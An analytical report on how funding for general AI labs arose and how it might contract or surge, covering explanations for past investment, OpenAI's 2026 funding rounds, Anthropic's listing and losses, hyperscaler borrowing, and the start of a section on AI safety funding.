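Almost any large deal of 2023 fits all six explanations. ChatGPT had just come out, labs had published their scaling curves, good researchers were expensive, cloud companies were competing, early patrons had kept the labs alive, and investors were crowding into a few companies. The explanations differ more on the earlier years, and on who would be expected to provide the money and in what form.

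| View | When money should have moved | Who should have paid | Form of the money | Does the record agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | within months of each public success | investors who had refused before | venture equity | in 2023 yes; hardly at all in 2016; only a few funders in 2020 |
| Scaling results | after the curves of 2017 and 2020 | anyone who could afford a large training run | large sums set aside for computing | partly; Microsoft paid in 2019, and most venture funds waited until 2023 |
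| Scarce researchers | when experts were fewest, 2012 to 2014 | companies with profitable products to improve | purchases of whole companies, high pay | well for 2012 to 2014, badly for 2023 |
| Rivalry | soon after a competitor's gain | cloud companies | credits and exclusive contracts | in 2019 and 2023 yes; in January 2018 no |
| Early believers | before any proof, from 2010 | rich people who already cared about general AI | gifts and small stakes | yes until 2022, but the sums were too small |
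| Investment cycle | while money was cheap, until early 2022 | venture funds | venture equity in successive rounds | in 2021 and early 2022 yes; in 2023 the opposite |

The most informative cases are ones where an explanation predicts funding but little came, such as Baidu after its 2017 scaling curves and Microsoft in January 2018. The explanation's defenders can always reply that some other condition was missing.

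### Did minds change, or only who could pay?

If beliefs changed, the same funder should refuse at first and agree later without having become much richer, as Microsoft did between January 2018 and July 2019. If only the payers changed, the believers of 2010 should have been right all along but short of cash until a richer funder arrived, as seems to have happened when DeepMind moved from Thiel's fund to Google in 2014.

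Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, compared optimism about AI with investment across listed American companies. They measured each company's optimism by finding the sentences about AI in transcripts of its quarterly calls with investors and subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. Almost none of the companies counted as optimistic in 2016, but nearly a quarter did by the third quarter of 2025. The optimistic companies' investment grew more slowly than other companies' in 2023, but about 25 percentage points faster in the first three quarters of 2025.

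By then, many companies were optimistic about AI, but few were spending heavily. The optimists' spending on buildings and equipment grew by 11% in 2025, and ten of those eleven percentage points came from the very largest companies, mostly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many of the others hardly raised their investment. Apple was also optimistic, but *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) identifies it as the giant that did not sharply increase its spending. It has as much cash as its rivals, but it doesn't rent out computing power. Some of the optimism may be for show, since companies can talk up AI on a call without investing in it.

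*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares each company's AI beta on 26 September 2025, a measure of how closely its shares move with AI, with the growth in its capital expenditure over the following months. After adjusting for industry and nine other company characteristics, one extra unit of beta went with growth about nine points higher. The same adjustments removed most of the link between beta and research spending. Beta was measured before the spending, which supports the idea that investors' enthusiasm caused the building but doesn't prove it. A company's shares may move with AI because investors already know that it plans to build.

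Companies' spending might reveal how much they expect AI to raise productivity. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume that companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even. In their model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so a jump in investment reveals the jump in productivity that companies expect. Five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026. AI would have to make its sector about 2.7 times as productive to justify the investment projected to 2027.

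That inference fails if companies are spending because they fear losing a race. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models companies competing for a few dominant positions, using figures from company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much if customers respond weakly to price. At 1.5 times, a third of the spending comes from the race, so treating all of it as confidence in the technology would overestimate that confidence. Both papers fit a model to much the same spending, so neither can show that its account of the motive is right.

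Investors' beliefs about one another may also have changed. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, high share prices pay for rapid building, and prices stay high only as long as investors expect them to. This is a theory, not an estimate, but under it money could arrive without anyone revising the odds of general AI.

The bond market is the best place to look for a change of belief among investors with no stake in AI companies. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term interest rates fell mainly around releases that forecasters took as good news about progress, so investors seem to be reacting to the technology. But the study's data begin with ChatGPT, and the dispute is largely about the years before it.

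The Microsoft case would be stronger evidence alongside similar records from other funders. Venture funds write memos when they turn a company down. Memos from funds that refused shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before 2022 and bought them afterwards would settle most of the disagreement, if they gave each fund's estimate of success at both dates. If the estimates were similar but the funds invested more, only their ability to pay would have changed.

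### One driver, or several obstacles?

Any one of four doubts could have stopped a funder. The method might not work, more spending might not bring more return, there might be no buyer for the lab if it failed, and the money might run out before the research paid off. If the six views explain how different doubts were overcome, overcoming one would have achieved little while the others remained. If they are alternative explanations, any strong one would have been enough on its own.

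A lab inside Google hardly faced the last two doubts, because its parent could wait and the lab needed no buyer. Google paid for DeepMind and for its own language models without help from patrons or venture funds. Rivalry and profits might therefore have been enough to get general AI funded somewhere. The case that several obstacles held back funding is much stronger for independent labs, and two that took another route help test it.

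Vicarious, a Californian company founded in 2010, the same year as DeepMind, also set out to build general intelligence, using designs inspired by the brain. In March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind, Vicarious raised $40 million from investors including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. According to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022), it raised $250 million in all, from backers who also included Jeff Bezos and Samsung. That is about five times what DeepMind raised before its sale, so famous investors were willing to fund general AI in the 2010s, even without a product.

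Vicarious was selling robots that automated awkward tasks by the time Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought it in 2022 for an undisclosed price. IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company* reports that a smaller team went to DeepMind with Vicarious's technology chief, Dileep George. Vicarious had patient backers and eventually a buyer, but it had no curve showing that ten times the money would buy a predictably better system, and no cloud company put billions into it.

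Numenta is a clearer test of whether a founder's patience is enough to attract capital. Jeff Hawkins, known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded it in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to work out how the brain's cortex produces intelligence and build machines on that principle. Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* reports that the foundation awarded Numenta $2.7 million when the company was 19 years old. Numenta later moved the research into a non-profit with seven full-time staff. Hawkins's commitment over nearly two decades did not attract large sums to a method that lacked a striking public result.

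In both cases belief was roughly the same but the method was different, which favours the demonstration and scaling views over the patron view. The cases can't show whether demonstrations or scaling mattered more, because neither company had either. Managers' choices also matter. Hawkins may not have wanted billions, and Vicarious might have attracted more capital if it had not turned to robots.

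The large Chinese technology companies had nearly everything except a belief that general AI would pay. Baidu had bid for Hinton's team in 2012 and had a language model by 2019. Experts quoted in *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) described venture and state funding for Chinese AI as practically unlimited, until investors became stricter and funding fell in 2019. China did very well at facial recognition, which had ready customers. Yet Fortune (2023) reports that ChatGPT seemed to surprise the Chinese giants, after a decade of heavy investment in AI.

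Chinese technology companies then moved fast. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that Alibaba alone put billions into at least five generative AI start-ups. So cash and rivalry did not produce a race to general AI before 2022, but a foreign company's success with customers did produce something like one. American limits on chip sales don't explain the earlier restraint well, because the broad ones began only in October 2022. Politics explains it better, because a chatbot that gives unacceptable answers is a bigger danger to its owner in China, which lowers the expected return on building one.

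Even afterwards, rivalry didn't affect every company's spending equally. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* puts Alibaba's commitment at about $53 billion over three years, while Tencent's quarterly capital expenditure fell in late 2025 as it protected its profits.

The only randomised evidence on rivalry comes from ordinary companies. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a European Central Bank survey of 3,316 firms in 12 countries. They asked each firm to guess how many similar firms had invested in AI, at home and in Germany, France and Italy, and then told a random half the true figures. Most guesses were too low. The firms given the true figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% for the rest.

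Baumann and colleagues then separated news about domestic rivals from news about foreign ones. When a firm raised its estimate of the share of domestic rivals investing in AI by one percentage point, its own planned share rose by 0.57 points. News about foreign rivals had no detectable effect. This partly fits the Chinese case, since Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent compete mainly with each other, but an American product prompted them to invest.

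An earlier experiment in Italy found an effect of this kind for robots but almost none for AI, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Together, the two results indicate that rivalry is a real cause, but its size is uncertain. Both also concern plans to use AI, and a parts manufacturer in Portugal faces a very different decision from a cloud company choosing whether to fund a lab.

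There are too few known cases to show whether the drivers were substitutes for one another. Four obstacles, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, but the record offers perhaps half a dozen well-known labs and companies, which also differ in country, founder and luck. Labs that raised nothing are mostly forgotten. Settling the question would take a list of every organisation that declared general AI as its aim between 2010 and 2022, including the failures, with the funders each approached and their reasons for refusing. The drivers were substitutes if labs that had cleared three obstacles raised almost as much as those that had cleared all four, but not if they raised next to nothing.

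### Would the surge of 2023 have come without ChatGPT?

Funders promised the three leading independent labs $17.75 billion between January and October 2023. More than half of that was Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI, which had been in preparation since the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT more plausibly explains the other $7.75 billion, promised to Anthropic and Inflection.

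Among ordinary start-ups, AI's share of funding jumped after ChatGPT's release, mostly because funding for other companies fell. Dowd (2023), in *It's been a tough year to raise VC—unless you're an AI startup*, used records from Carta, a company that keeps shareholder registers. AI companies' share of Series A money rose from 10% in the last quarter of 2022 to 27% in the next. Their own funding rose by 58%, to $754 million, while everyone else's fell by 54%, to just under $2.1 billion. If the others' funding had held steady, AI's share would have reached only about 14%. The slump elsewhere began before ChatGPT and had other causes, so ChatGPT does not explain most of the jump.

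Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect using difference-in-differences. They used Eisfeldt and colleagues' exposure scores to compare more and less exposed start-ups before and after the release, in a sample of 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. Exposure raised a start-up's chance of getting venture funding by 21%. Venture firms that had specialised in exposed markets made 7% more investments, but their average first investment shrank by 12%, and the total they invested did not change significantly. ChatGPT seems to have redistributed venture money more than it increased it, at least among small companies that use AI.

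The method works only if the two groups were moving in parallel before the event. Gupta and colleagues found that employment met this condition. But in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), three of four comparisons built around November 2022 failed the test for parallel movement, and the fourth showed no effect after that date. An analyst who skipped the test could credit ChatGPT with trends that began before its release.

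Spending on data centres rose later still. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five big spenders' total was $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, then rose 51% in 2024. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* dates the shift to 2023, using capital expenditure as a share of revenue. AI spending may have risen earlier than the flat total suggests, because Amazon's figure, which also covers warehouses, fell by $11 billion in 2023 while Microsoft's rose by $4 billion. Either way, promises to labs came within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and most of the construction came a year or more later, when the companies could also see what customers were paying.

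Without ChatGPT, Microsoft would probably still have funded OpenAI. Amazon would have had less reason to hurry, because no famous chatbot would have been tied to a competitor's cloud. But several labs already had models good enough for a public chatbot, and one of them would probably have released one within a year or two, so the absence of ChatGPT would most likely have caused a delay.

Two sets of documents would test that guess. Drafts of Microsoft's offer from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 would show how much the price and terms changed afterward. Amazon's and Google's internal papers on Anthropic from 2022 would show whether either company was considering an investment of billions before the release.

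## How fast capability funding could contract or surge from here

Capability funding at the end of 2026 comes from five main sources, and some can stop much faster than others. A stock-market investor can sell in seconds, but a lab that has signed a ten-year computing contract still owes the money even if its backers lose interest.

| Source of money | Time needed to stop | What happened in 2026 |
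|---|---|---|
| Stock-market investors | days | CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15% on 14 October |
| Investors in private rounds | weeks | OpenAI cut its target from $30bn in September to about $20bn by the end of October |
| Bond buyers and other lenders | weeks to months | by one count, new AI debt fell from $113bn in June to $23bn in September |
| Cloud companies' own profits | quarters | forecasts of spending in 2027 were still rising in October |
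| Signed contracts for computing, power and buildings | years | Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4bn |

When a company's share price falls, it keeps the money it has already raised but gets less for any new shares it issues. US-listed companies raised about $430 billion in 2026 by selling additional shares, and 45% of that went to AI-related companies, according to the journalist 龙 in *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱*, an October article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn about money as AI's biggest bottleneck. Share prices can also move on very little news. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, describes a fall across the sector on 8 October after a single report.

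Lenders react more slowly because most hold loans and bonds for years and decide only whether to make new ones. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that they had become frightened and exasperated by mid-October. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) charts an 80% fall in new AI debt between June and September. But a Goldman Sachs trader quoted in the Wallstreetcn article blames a jump in long-term interest rates partly on the huge volume of bonds that hyperscalers and chip companies sold in September. Both could be right if Parekh's figure mostly counts borrowing for particular data centres, where lenders were most nervous.

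Computing contracts last the longest. InterCapital lists Anthropic's commitments to Amazon for ten years from 2026, to SpaceX until May 2029, and to Google and Broadcom from 2027 to 2031. Most of that spending is still ahead, so a lab's computing bill could rise for several years even after it lost its investors.

### OpenAI's two rounds

In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round, probably the largest private round until then, at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Amazon accounted for about $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank for about $30 billion each, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI closes $122 billion funding round at $852 billion valuation*. Martin Peers stressed in *OpenAI's Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021* that the total consisted of commitments.

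Some OpenAI backers questioned its $852bn valuation within weeks. Financial Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) also quotes Jai Das, a venture investor with no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, who called OpenAI "the Netscape of AI", a reference to the early web browser company that Microsoft overtook. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, replied that investors still supported the company and that the money gave it a lot of flexibility.

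In September OpenAI asked investors for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and a week later it cut the target to about $20 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, cites a Financial Times report that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. The first closing raised about $11 billion, and in December OpenAI was still looking for the rest, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. One adviser told the newspaper that none of his wealthy clients wanted to take part. Sixteen months earlier, when OpenAI raised $8.3 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, investors had offered five times as much as it wanted (Fortune, 2025).

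Price explains part of this, so it doesn't necessarily show a loss of faith in OpenAI. The new valuation of $1.25 trillion was 47% higher than the $852 billion valuation in March, and OpenAI had lowered its asking price by only 11%. Someone who refuses to buy at $1.25 trillion might accept $852 billion.

The big change between the March and autumn rounds was that no company with chips or cloud services to sell put in tens of billions in the autumn. In March, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied roughly $110 billion, and everyone else supplied about $12 billion. The expected investors in the autumn were funds from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed MGX, and the venture firms Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. The $11 billion first closing was about as much as the other investors had supplied in March. Founders Fund's expected participation shows how much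 had changed since 2012, when it pulled out of DeepMind's third round partly because of the price.

Investors also disliked how little OpenAI disclosed about its finances, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. In September, OpenAI told them that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's figure does. The drop therefore came largely from a change in accounting rather than lost customers, but it still gave investors a reason to distrust OpenAI's next figure. International Business Times' *OpenAI is reportedly struggling to raise $20 billion as revenue falls short* (2026) adds that annualised revenue was 20% below OpenAI's own target.

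The Financial Times thought it too soon to say OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026). Its reporting on the funding round relies on unnamed sources, some of whom may be bargaining for a lower price.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The $83 offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the range that press reports had suggested. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the close, investors who had bought at the offer price were up 17%, and those who had bought at the opening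 price were down 13%.

The listing came during a sell-off (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, 2026) and only 36 days after CoreWeave's worst day. That same autumn, one lab struggled to raise $20 billion while its closest competitor raised four times as much. Investors were still funding general AI, but they had become choosier about which labs they would fund and at what price.

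OpenAI and Anthropic also compete for the same investors. Sequoia had backed OpenAI since 2021 and was preparing to invest in Anthropic in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to finish its round before Anthropic listed, and one investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from the listing.

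Investors in a private round can refuse to provide the next sum, but the buyers of Anthropic's listed shares have already paid, and if they change their minds they can only sell to somebody else. They can't easily force the company to spend less either, because a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Existing shareholders also sold shares in the offering and received the money for them, so Anthropic may have raised less than the headline figure.

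### Why Anthropic's net loss was so large

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but its operating loss, the gap between revenue and the cost of running the business, was only $693 million. Most of the difference was a $72.4 billion accounting charge on convertible notes, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The remaining $7.6 billion came from other items outside the business's operations.

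Suppose a lab borrows $1 billion on notes that convert into 100 million shares at $10 each. The lab does well, and its shares rise to $30. It still has the $1 billion and will hand over the same 100 million shares, but those shares are now worth $3 billion. The lab's accounts therefore show a $2 billion increase in what it owes, recorded as a loss that grows as the share price rises.

Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026) explains that the charge uses no cash. Existing shareholders do lose part of the company to the noteholders, but they accepted that when Anthropic issued the notes. The business generated $3.9 billion of cash in the same half-year, the first time that figure was positive.

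The third quarter was weaker. Revenue was $17 billion and the net loss was $23.3 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The charge on the notes came to $94 billion for the first nine months, so it probably accounts for nearly $22 billion of the quarter's loss. But Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and its adjusted margin, which excludes pay in shares, fell from 19% to 11%. Those two facts are better evidence of weakness than the $104 billion net loss for the nine months.

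### How long a lab can last after a failed round

A lab's runway is the time until it runs out of cash. Suppose a lab has $40 billion in the bank, earns $30 billion a year and spends $60 billion a year. Computing contracts commit it to $35 billion of that spending, and it could cut the other $25 billion, which goes to staff, marketing and short-term computing. It tries to raise $20 billion.

| Outcome | Cash | Cash used per year | Runway |
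|---|---|---|---|
| The round succeeds | $60bn | $30bn | 24 months |
| The round fails | $40bn | $30bn | 16 months |
| The round fails and revenue is 20% lower | $40bn | $36bn | 13 months |
| The same, and the lab halves the costs it can cut | $40bn | $23.5bn | 20 months |

A 20% revenue miss costs $6 billion, which raises yearly cash use by a fifth because costs are twice revenue. The cuts in the last row more than make up for it, but they would probably slow the lab's research and growth, and so make the next round harder to raise.

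The table assumes that costs stay flat, but labs' contracts usually call for more computing each year. If the lab's bill rises by $20 billion in the second year, its runway is about 14 months without the new money and 19 months with it. The $20 billion in new money then extends the runway by less than five months instead of eight.

A lab's trouble would start well before its cash ran out. American accounting rules require managers to disclose any substantial doubt about whether their company can pay its bills for a year after it issues its accounts. A lab with 16 months of cash would have less than a year's worth after four months. Staff and customers might leave after such a disclosure, and in the financing-risk model this kind of damage makes the fear of a failed round come true.

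OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore. At that rate, the $11 billion it had raised by December would cover about ten weeks, and a full $20 billion about four and a half months. The $122 billion from March would cover 27 months if all of it arrived and losses stayed flat. Operating loss is only a rough guide to cash use, because it includes pay in shares and omits some equipment spending. Still, the autumn round was too small to decide whether OpenAI survives 2027. It mattered mainly as a test of whether investors would still pay a higher price than in March, and the result was bad.

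Anthropic is much safer in the short run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that before the listing the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It has to spend $70 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, which would nearly cover that bill, so it would need its cash mainly for staff and new contracts.

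The later years are a much larger bet. In October Reuters put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion or more over a decade, and the amended filing two weeks later listed $895.4 billion. The two totals may include different things, or Anthropic may have signed large new contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside the stated total.

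### When the richest companies have to borrow

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for their data centres from profits, so lenders had little say in that spending, but this is changing. Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, against $1.1 trillion of operating cash flow (the cash their businesses generate), according to the Wallstreetcn article. Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than it generated in the second quarter of 2026, the first such quarter in its history, and Amazon's shortfall over the previous 12 months was $7.6 billion.

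Goldman estimates that the hyperscalers will have to borrow at least 35% of their 2027 spending, or more than $400 billion. That far exceeds the $100 billion gap between the two totals, probably because the companies also pay dividends and buy back shares, and some are much shorter of cash than others.

If lenders refused to provide any of that $400 billion, the hyperscalers could still spend about $780 billion of their own cash, slightly more than the $755 billion that forecasters expect the five biggest spenders to invest in 2026. The two figures may cover different companies, but they suggest that losing access to debt could stop spending from growing without making it fall. The hyperscalers could also cancel dividends and buybacks to spend more. For capital expenditure to halve, as it did in telecoms after 2000, managers would have to decide to cut it, or their other businesses would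 have to generate far less cash.

Large technology companies usually review spending plans every quarter. A manager who loses confidence can stop ordering chips for the following year, but buildings under construction are expensive to abandon. Meta kept raising its spending while its shares slumped in 2022. Investors now seem less patient. Alphabet's shares fell 12% on 29 October, the day after its results, and by the close on 30 October the Nasdaq index was nearly 8% below its record of 6 October.

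Borrowing has also become expensive for everyone. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5.3% in October. The US government borrowed nearly $2 trillion in its last financial year, so it competes with the hyperscalers for the same lenders. Between 22 September and 7 October, the return investors required on very long-term lending rose by almost half a percentage point, while two-year rates hardly moved. Lenders were therefore asking for more to tie up their money for decades, as AI companies want them to. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, asks whether enough capital exists to pay for everyone's plans. Hock Tan, who runs the chip designer Broadcom, told a conference in Singapore that capital was the biggest constraint.

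AI construction is also bigger, relative to the economy, than the booms it resembles. Parekh puts it at 3.6% of American GDP, against a peak of 2.2% for the railways and 1.1% for internet and telecoms. Parekh still expects companies to finish building, but more slowly. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, lists shortages of equipment and labour and slow permits among the causes of delay. These non-financial delays reduce spending in the short run and can look like a loss of confidence to anyone who watches only total spending.

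### How one lab's shortfall would spread

OpenAI owes its suppliers far more than it owes its investors. PitchBook (2026) puts OpenAI's infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion and argues that, because they are fixed while its revenue is not, the mismatch is manageable when growth speeds up and "existential when it does not". But suppliers can collect only what a company is able to pay. A lab that couldn't pay would first ask its suppliers to delay computing that it had not yet started to use, and they would probably agree, since otherwise their customer would go bankrupt.

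The cloud company would then have a half-finished data centre and a debt. CoreWeave shows how lenders react to that prospect. In October it had orders worth $104.2 billion, including more than $25 billion signed in the third quarter. But it has to pay for chips and buildings now, while its customers pay over several years. The $2.75 billion of bonds it had sold in April were trading below 80 cents on the dollar, so a new buyer would earn more than 15% a year. CoreWeave's payments on those bonds don't change, but new lenders will want a similar return.

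Suppose a cloud company borrows $10 billion at 9% for a data centre that earns 5% a year. It earns $500 million, pays $900 million in interest, and loses $400 million a year. At 15% interest it would lose $1 billion. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, used the 5% and 9% figures to argue that CoreWeave would lose money however large it grew. Defenders of the company would reply that chips rent for much more when computing is scarce, so the argument depends heavily on the 5%.

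Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost 8.81% of the sum insured per year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the usual assumption, that price implies a default risk of about 15% per year and just over 50% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because insurers also charge for bearing the uncertainty.

The damage would spread from lenders to chip companies. Cloud companies that can't borrow would order fewer chips, and Goldman warns that orders could drop sharply in 2027 and 2028 if financing problems delay construction. Nvidia would lose a customer and part of the $30 billion it invested in OpenAI. *AI's future runs through credit desks* (Gul, 2026) describes a $500 billion financing push by Nvidia, which ties its fortunes even more closely to its customers'. With lower profits, chip companies would have less to invest in the next lab. SoftBank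 could also pass the contraction on to AI labs, because it supplied about a quarter of OpenAI's March round and Parekh counts it among the borrowers for whom debt markets were tightening.

Anthropic has similar ties to its suppliers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan for a new company to borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying rent and the chips sold for less than the debt, lenders holding $4.5 billion of the riskiest notes would lose money first. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, would cover part of the fall in the chips' value for lenders of the safer $31 billion. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed. Anthropic also depends on its suppliers for sales, because nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

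The first stages of this chain can happen in a day. When CoreWeave's shares fell on 14 October, Oracle's fell more than 7% and Dell's more than 10%. Over five days, shares in AI data centres lost 7.9% and chip companies 7.6%, while the S&P 500 lost 0.17%. Investors evidently saw a problem with AI financing rather than the economy.

Whether the later stages would follow depends on how many labs are in trouble. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has already contracted for, so it might take over capacity that OpenAI gave up. The suppliers would then lose little more than some money on the switch. A general fall in demand for AI would be far worse, because OpenAI and Anthropic account for so many of the cloud companies' unfilled orders that no other customer is big enough to replace both.

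### What could bring more money in

Revenue is the fastest way to bring investors back. Anthropic brought in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as a year earlier. Judging by the half-year and quarterly totals, its quarterly growth slowed from about 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. But growing 45% every quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. One more quarter at that rate would bring Anthropic's annualized sales to nearly $100 billion, above the roughly $90 billion a year the company would owe if its commitments were spread evenly over a decade.

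Sceptics doubt such growth can last. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, and the company estimates that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Mowshowitz blames the weak third quarter on Anthropic's models, which users liked less than OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again. But his explanation implies that customers switch readily when a rival's model improves. Industry revenue might grow fast while no single lab could count on its share, and a lender depends on a particular lab's ability to repay.

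AI that speeds up AI research could bring a much larger surge in funding. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A lab that believes this has good reason to spend whatever it can raise, because it would gain a lot by getting there first and might lose its whole business by coming second.

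It is less obvious that faster research would need more outside money. Suppose AI doubles the useful results from each dollar of research computing. A lab that only wants the same results could halve its research budget, while a lab that values more results would spend at least as much as before. Past behaviour supports the optimists, because spending on the largest training runs kept growing even as better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance. Sceptics can answer that cheaper progress also helps imitators catch up, which lowers prices and makes debts harder to repay.

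Faster progress has not yet led investors to pay more. On 22 November OpenAI published figures showing that its pretraining loss had fallen much faster since February than in earlier years. Nine days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's funding round was still short of its target. Most investors had probably priced in rapid progress already, or could not tell from a loss curve how much of the profit OpenAI would keep.

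Governments could add money by investing, as the Emirati funds that were likely to lead OpenAI's autumn round are already doing. That deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region, so the funds would be buying influence over where data centres go as well as a stake. Governments could also become large customers, especially if they fear a rival country, as the US government feared Japan in the 1980s.

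Government funding can be slow because parliaments approve budgets once a year. A government can also become an obstacle to a lab's sales, as in Anthropic's legal dispute with the US Department of War. Landymore reports that fear of a regulatory crackdown, after Democrats won the midterm elections, helped push AI shares down. Labs might also agree to slow down. Pachocki proposed common limits on pretraining, and Anthropic's filing supports pacing only if the whole industry takes part. A binding agreement could reduce capability spending even if investors were eager to fund more.

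Money can return as quickly as it leaves, and Anthropic's $81.3 billion is an example. Data centres take longer, because builders need power connections, permits and electricians as well as cash. A surge in 2027 would therefore raise share prices and researchers' pay within weeks, and chip prices within months, but would not add much new computing capacity until 2028 or later.

### Which drivers have weakened

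Of the causes of abundant AI capital, cheap money has weakened most. Long-term interest rates are above 5%, lenders want more than 15% from the riskiest AI borrowers, and a round like OpenAI's autumn one would probably have filled easily in 2021. If funding follows a cycle, labs that need a new round every year should now have trouble, and OpenAI's autumn round fits that view. Anthropic's listing doesn't, unless it was the last big sale before investors pull back, which nobody can know yet.

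Demonstrations persuade investors less than they once did. In 2023 a popular chatbot was enough to attract capital. By 2026 a lab also had to show revenue figures that investors trusted and some prospect of paying for the computing it had ordered. Scaling results are technically as strong as ever, and the record of 2026 suggests that further spending still buys better models. But by the autumn lenders were asking who would repay their loans, which scaling results can't show.

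Scarce researchers still earn high pay, and Anthropic warns in its filing that staff might leave if they think it has given up on safety. But researchers no longer determine how much is spent. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September and $70 billion of computing commitments for the following year, about $13 million per employee. Donors matter even less. OpenAI lost about a hundred times as much in one quarter of 2026 as donors had given it between 2016 and 2019.

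Rivalry is the driver that could still sustain spending through a bad year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are still trying to match one another, and their spending plans for 2027 were rising even as their shares fell. They have less room to increase spending than before because they now need to borrow to pay for the growth, but they could maintain the 2026 level without borrowing if their advertising, shopping and cloud businesses keep earning. Each is more likely to cut spending if another does, and their early 2027 results will be the first chance to see whether any does.

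## Where money for AI safety comes from and how it grew

The companies and funds that put billions into general AI labs hope to get more back. Most of the people who pay for independent work on AI safety expect no return, and there are far fewer of them. Safety funding has therefore grown on a different schedule from investment in the labs. In 2023, when funders promised three labs up to $17.75 billion, the largest donor to AI safety gave about $46 million. The big increase in safety funding came in 2025.

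### Estimates from 2017 to 2026

Nobody publishes official statistics on AI safety funding. The totals come from people in the field who added up grants, and they used different definitions of what counts.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9m | spending on AI safety, as the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated it |
| 2019 | about $40m | money from the effective altruism movement, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated it |
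| 2024 | about $111m | outside grants for research on risks from advanced AI |
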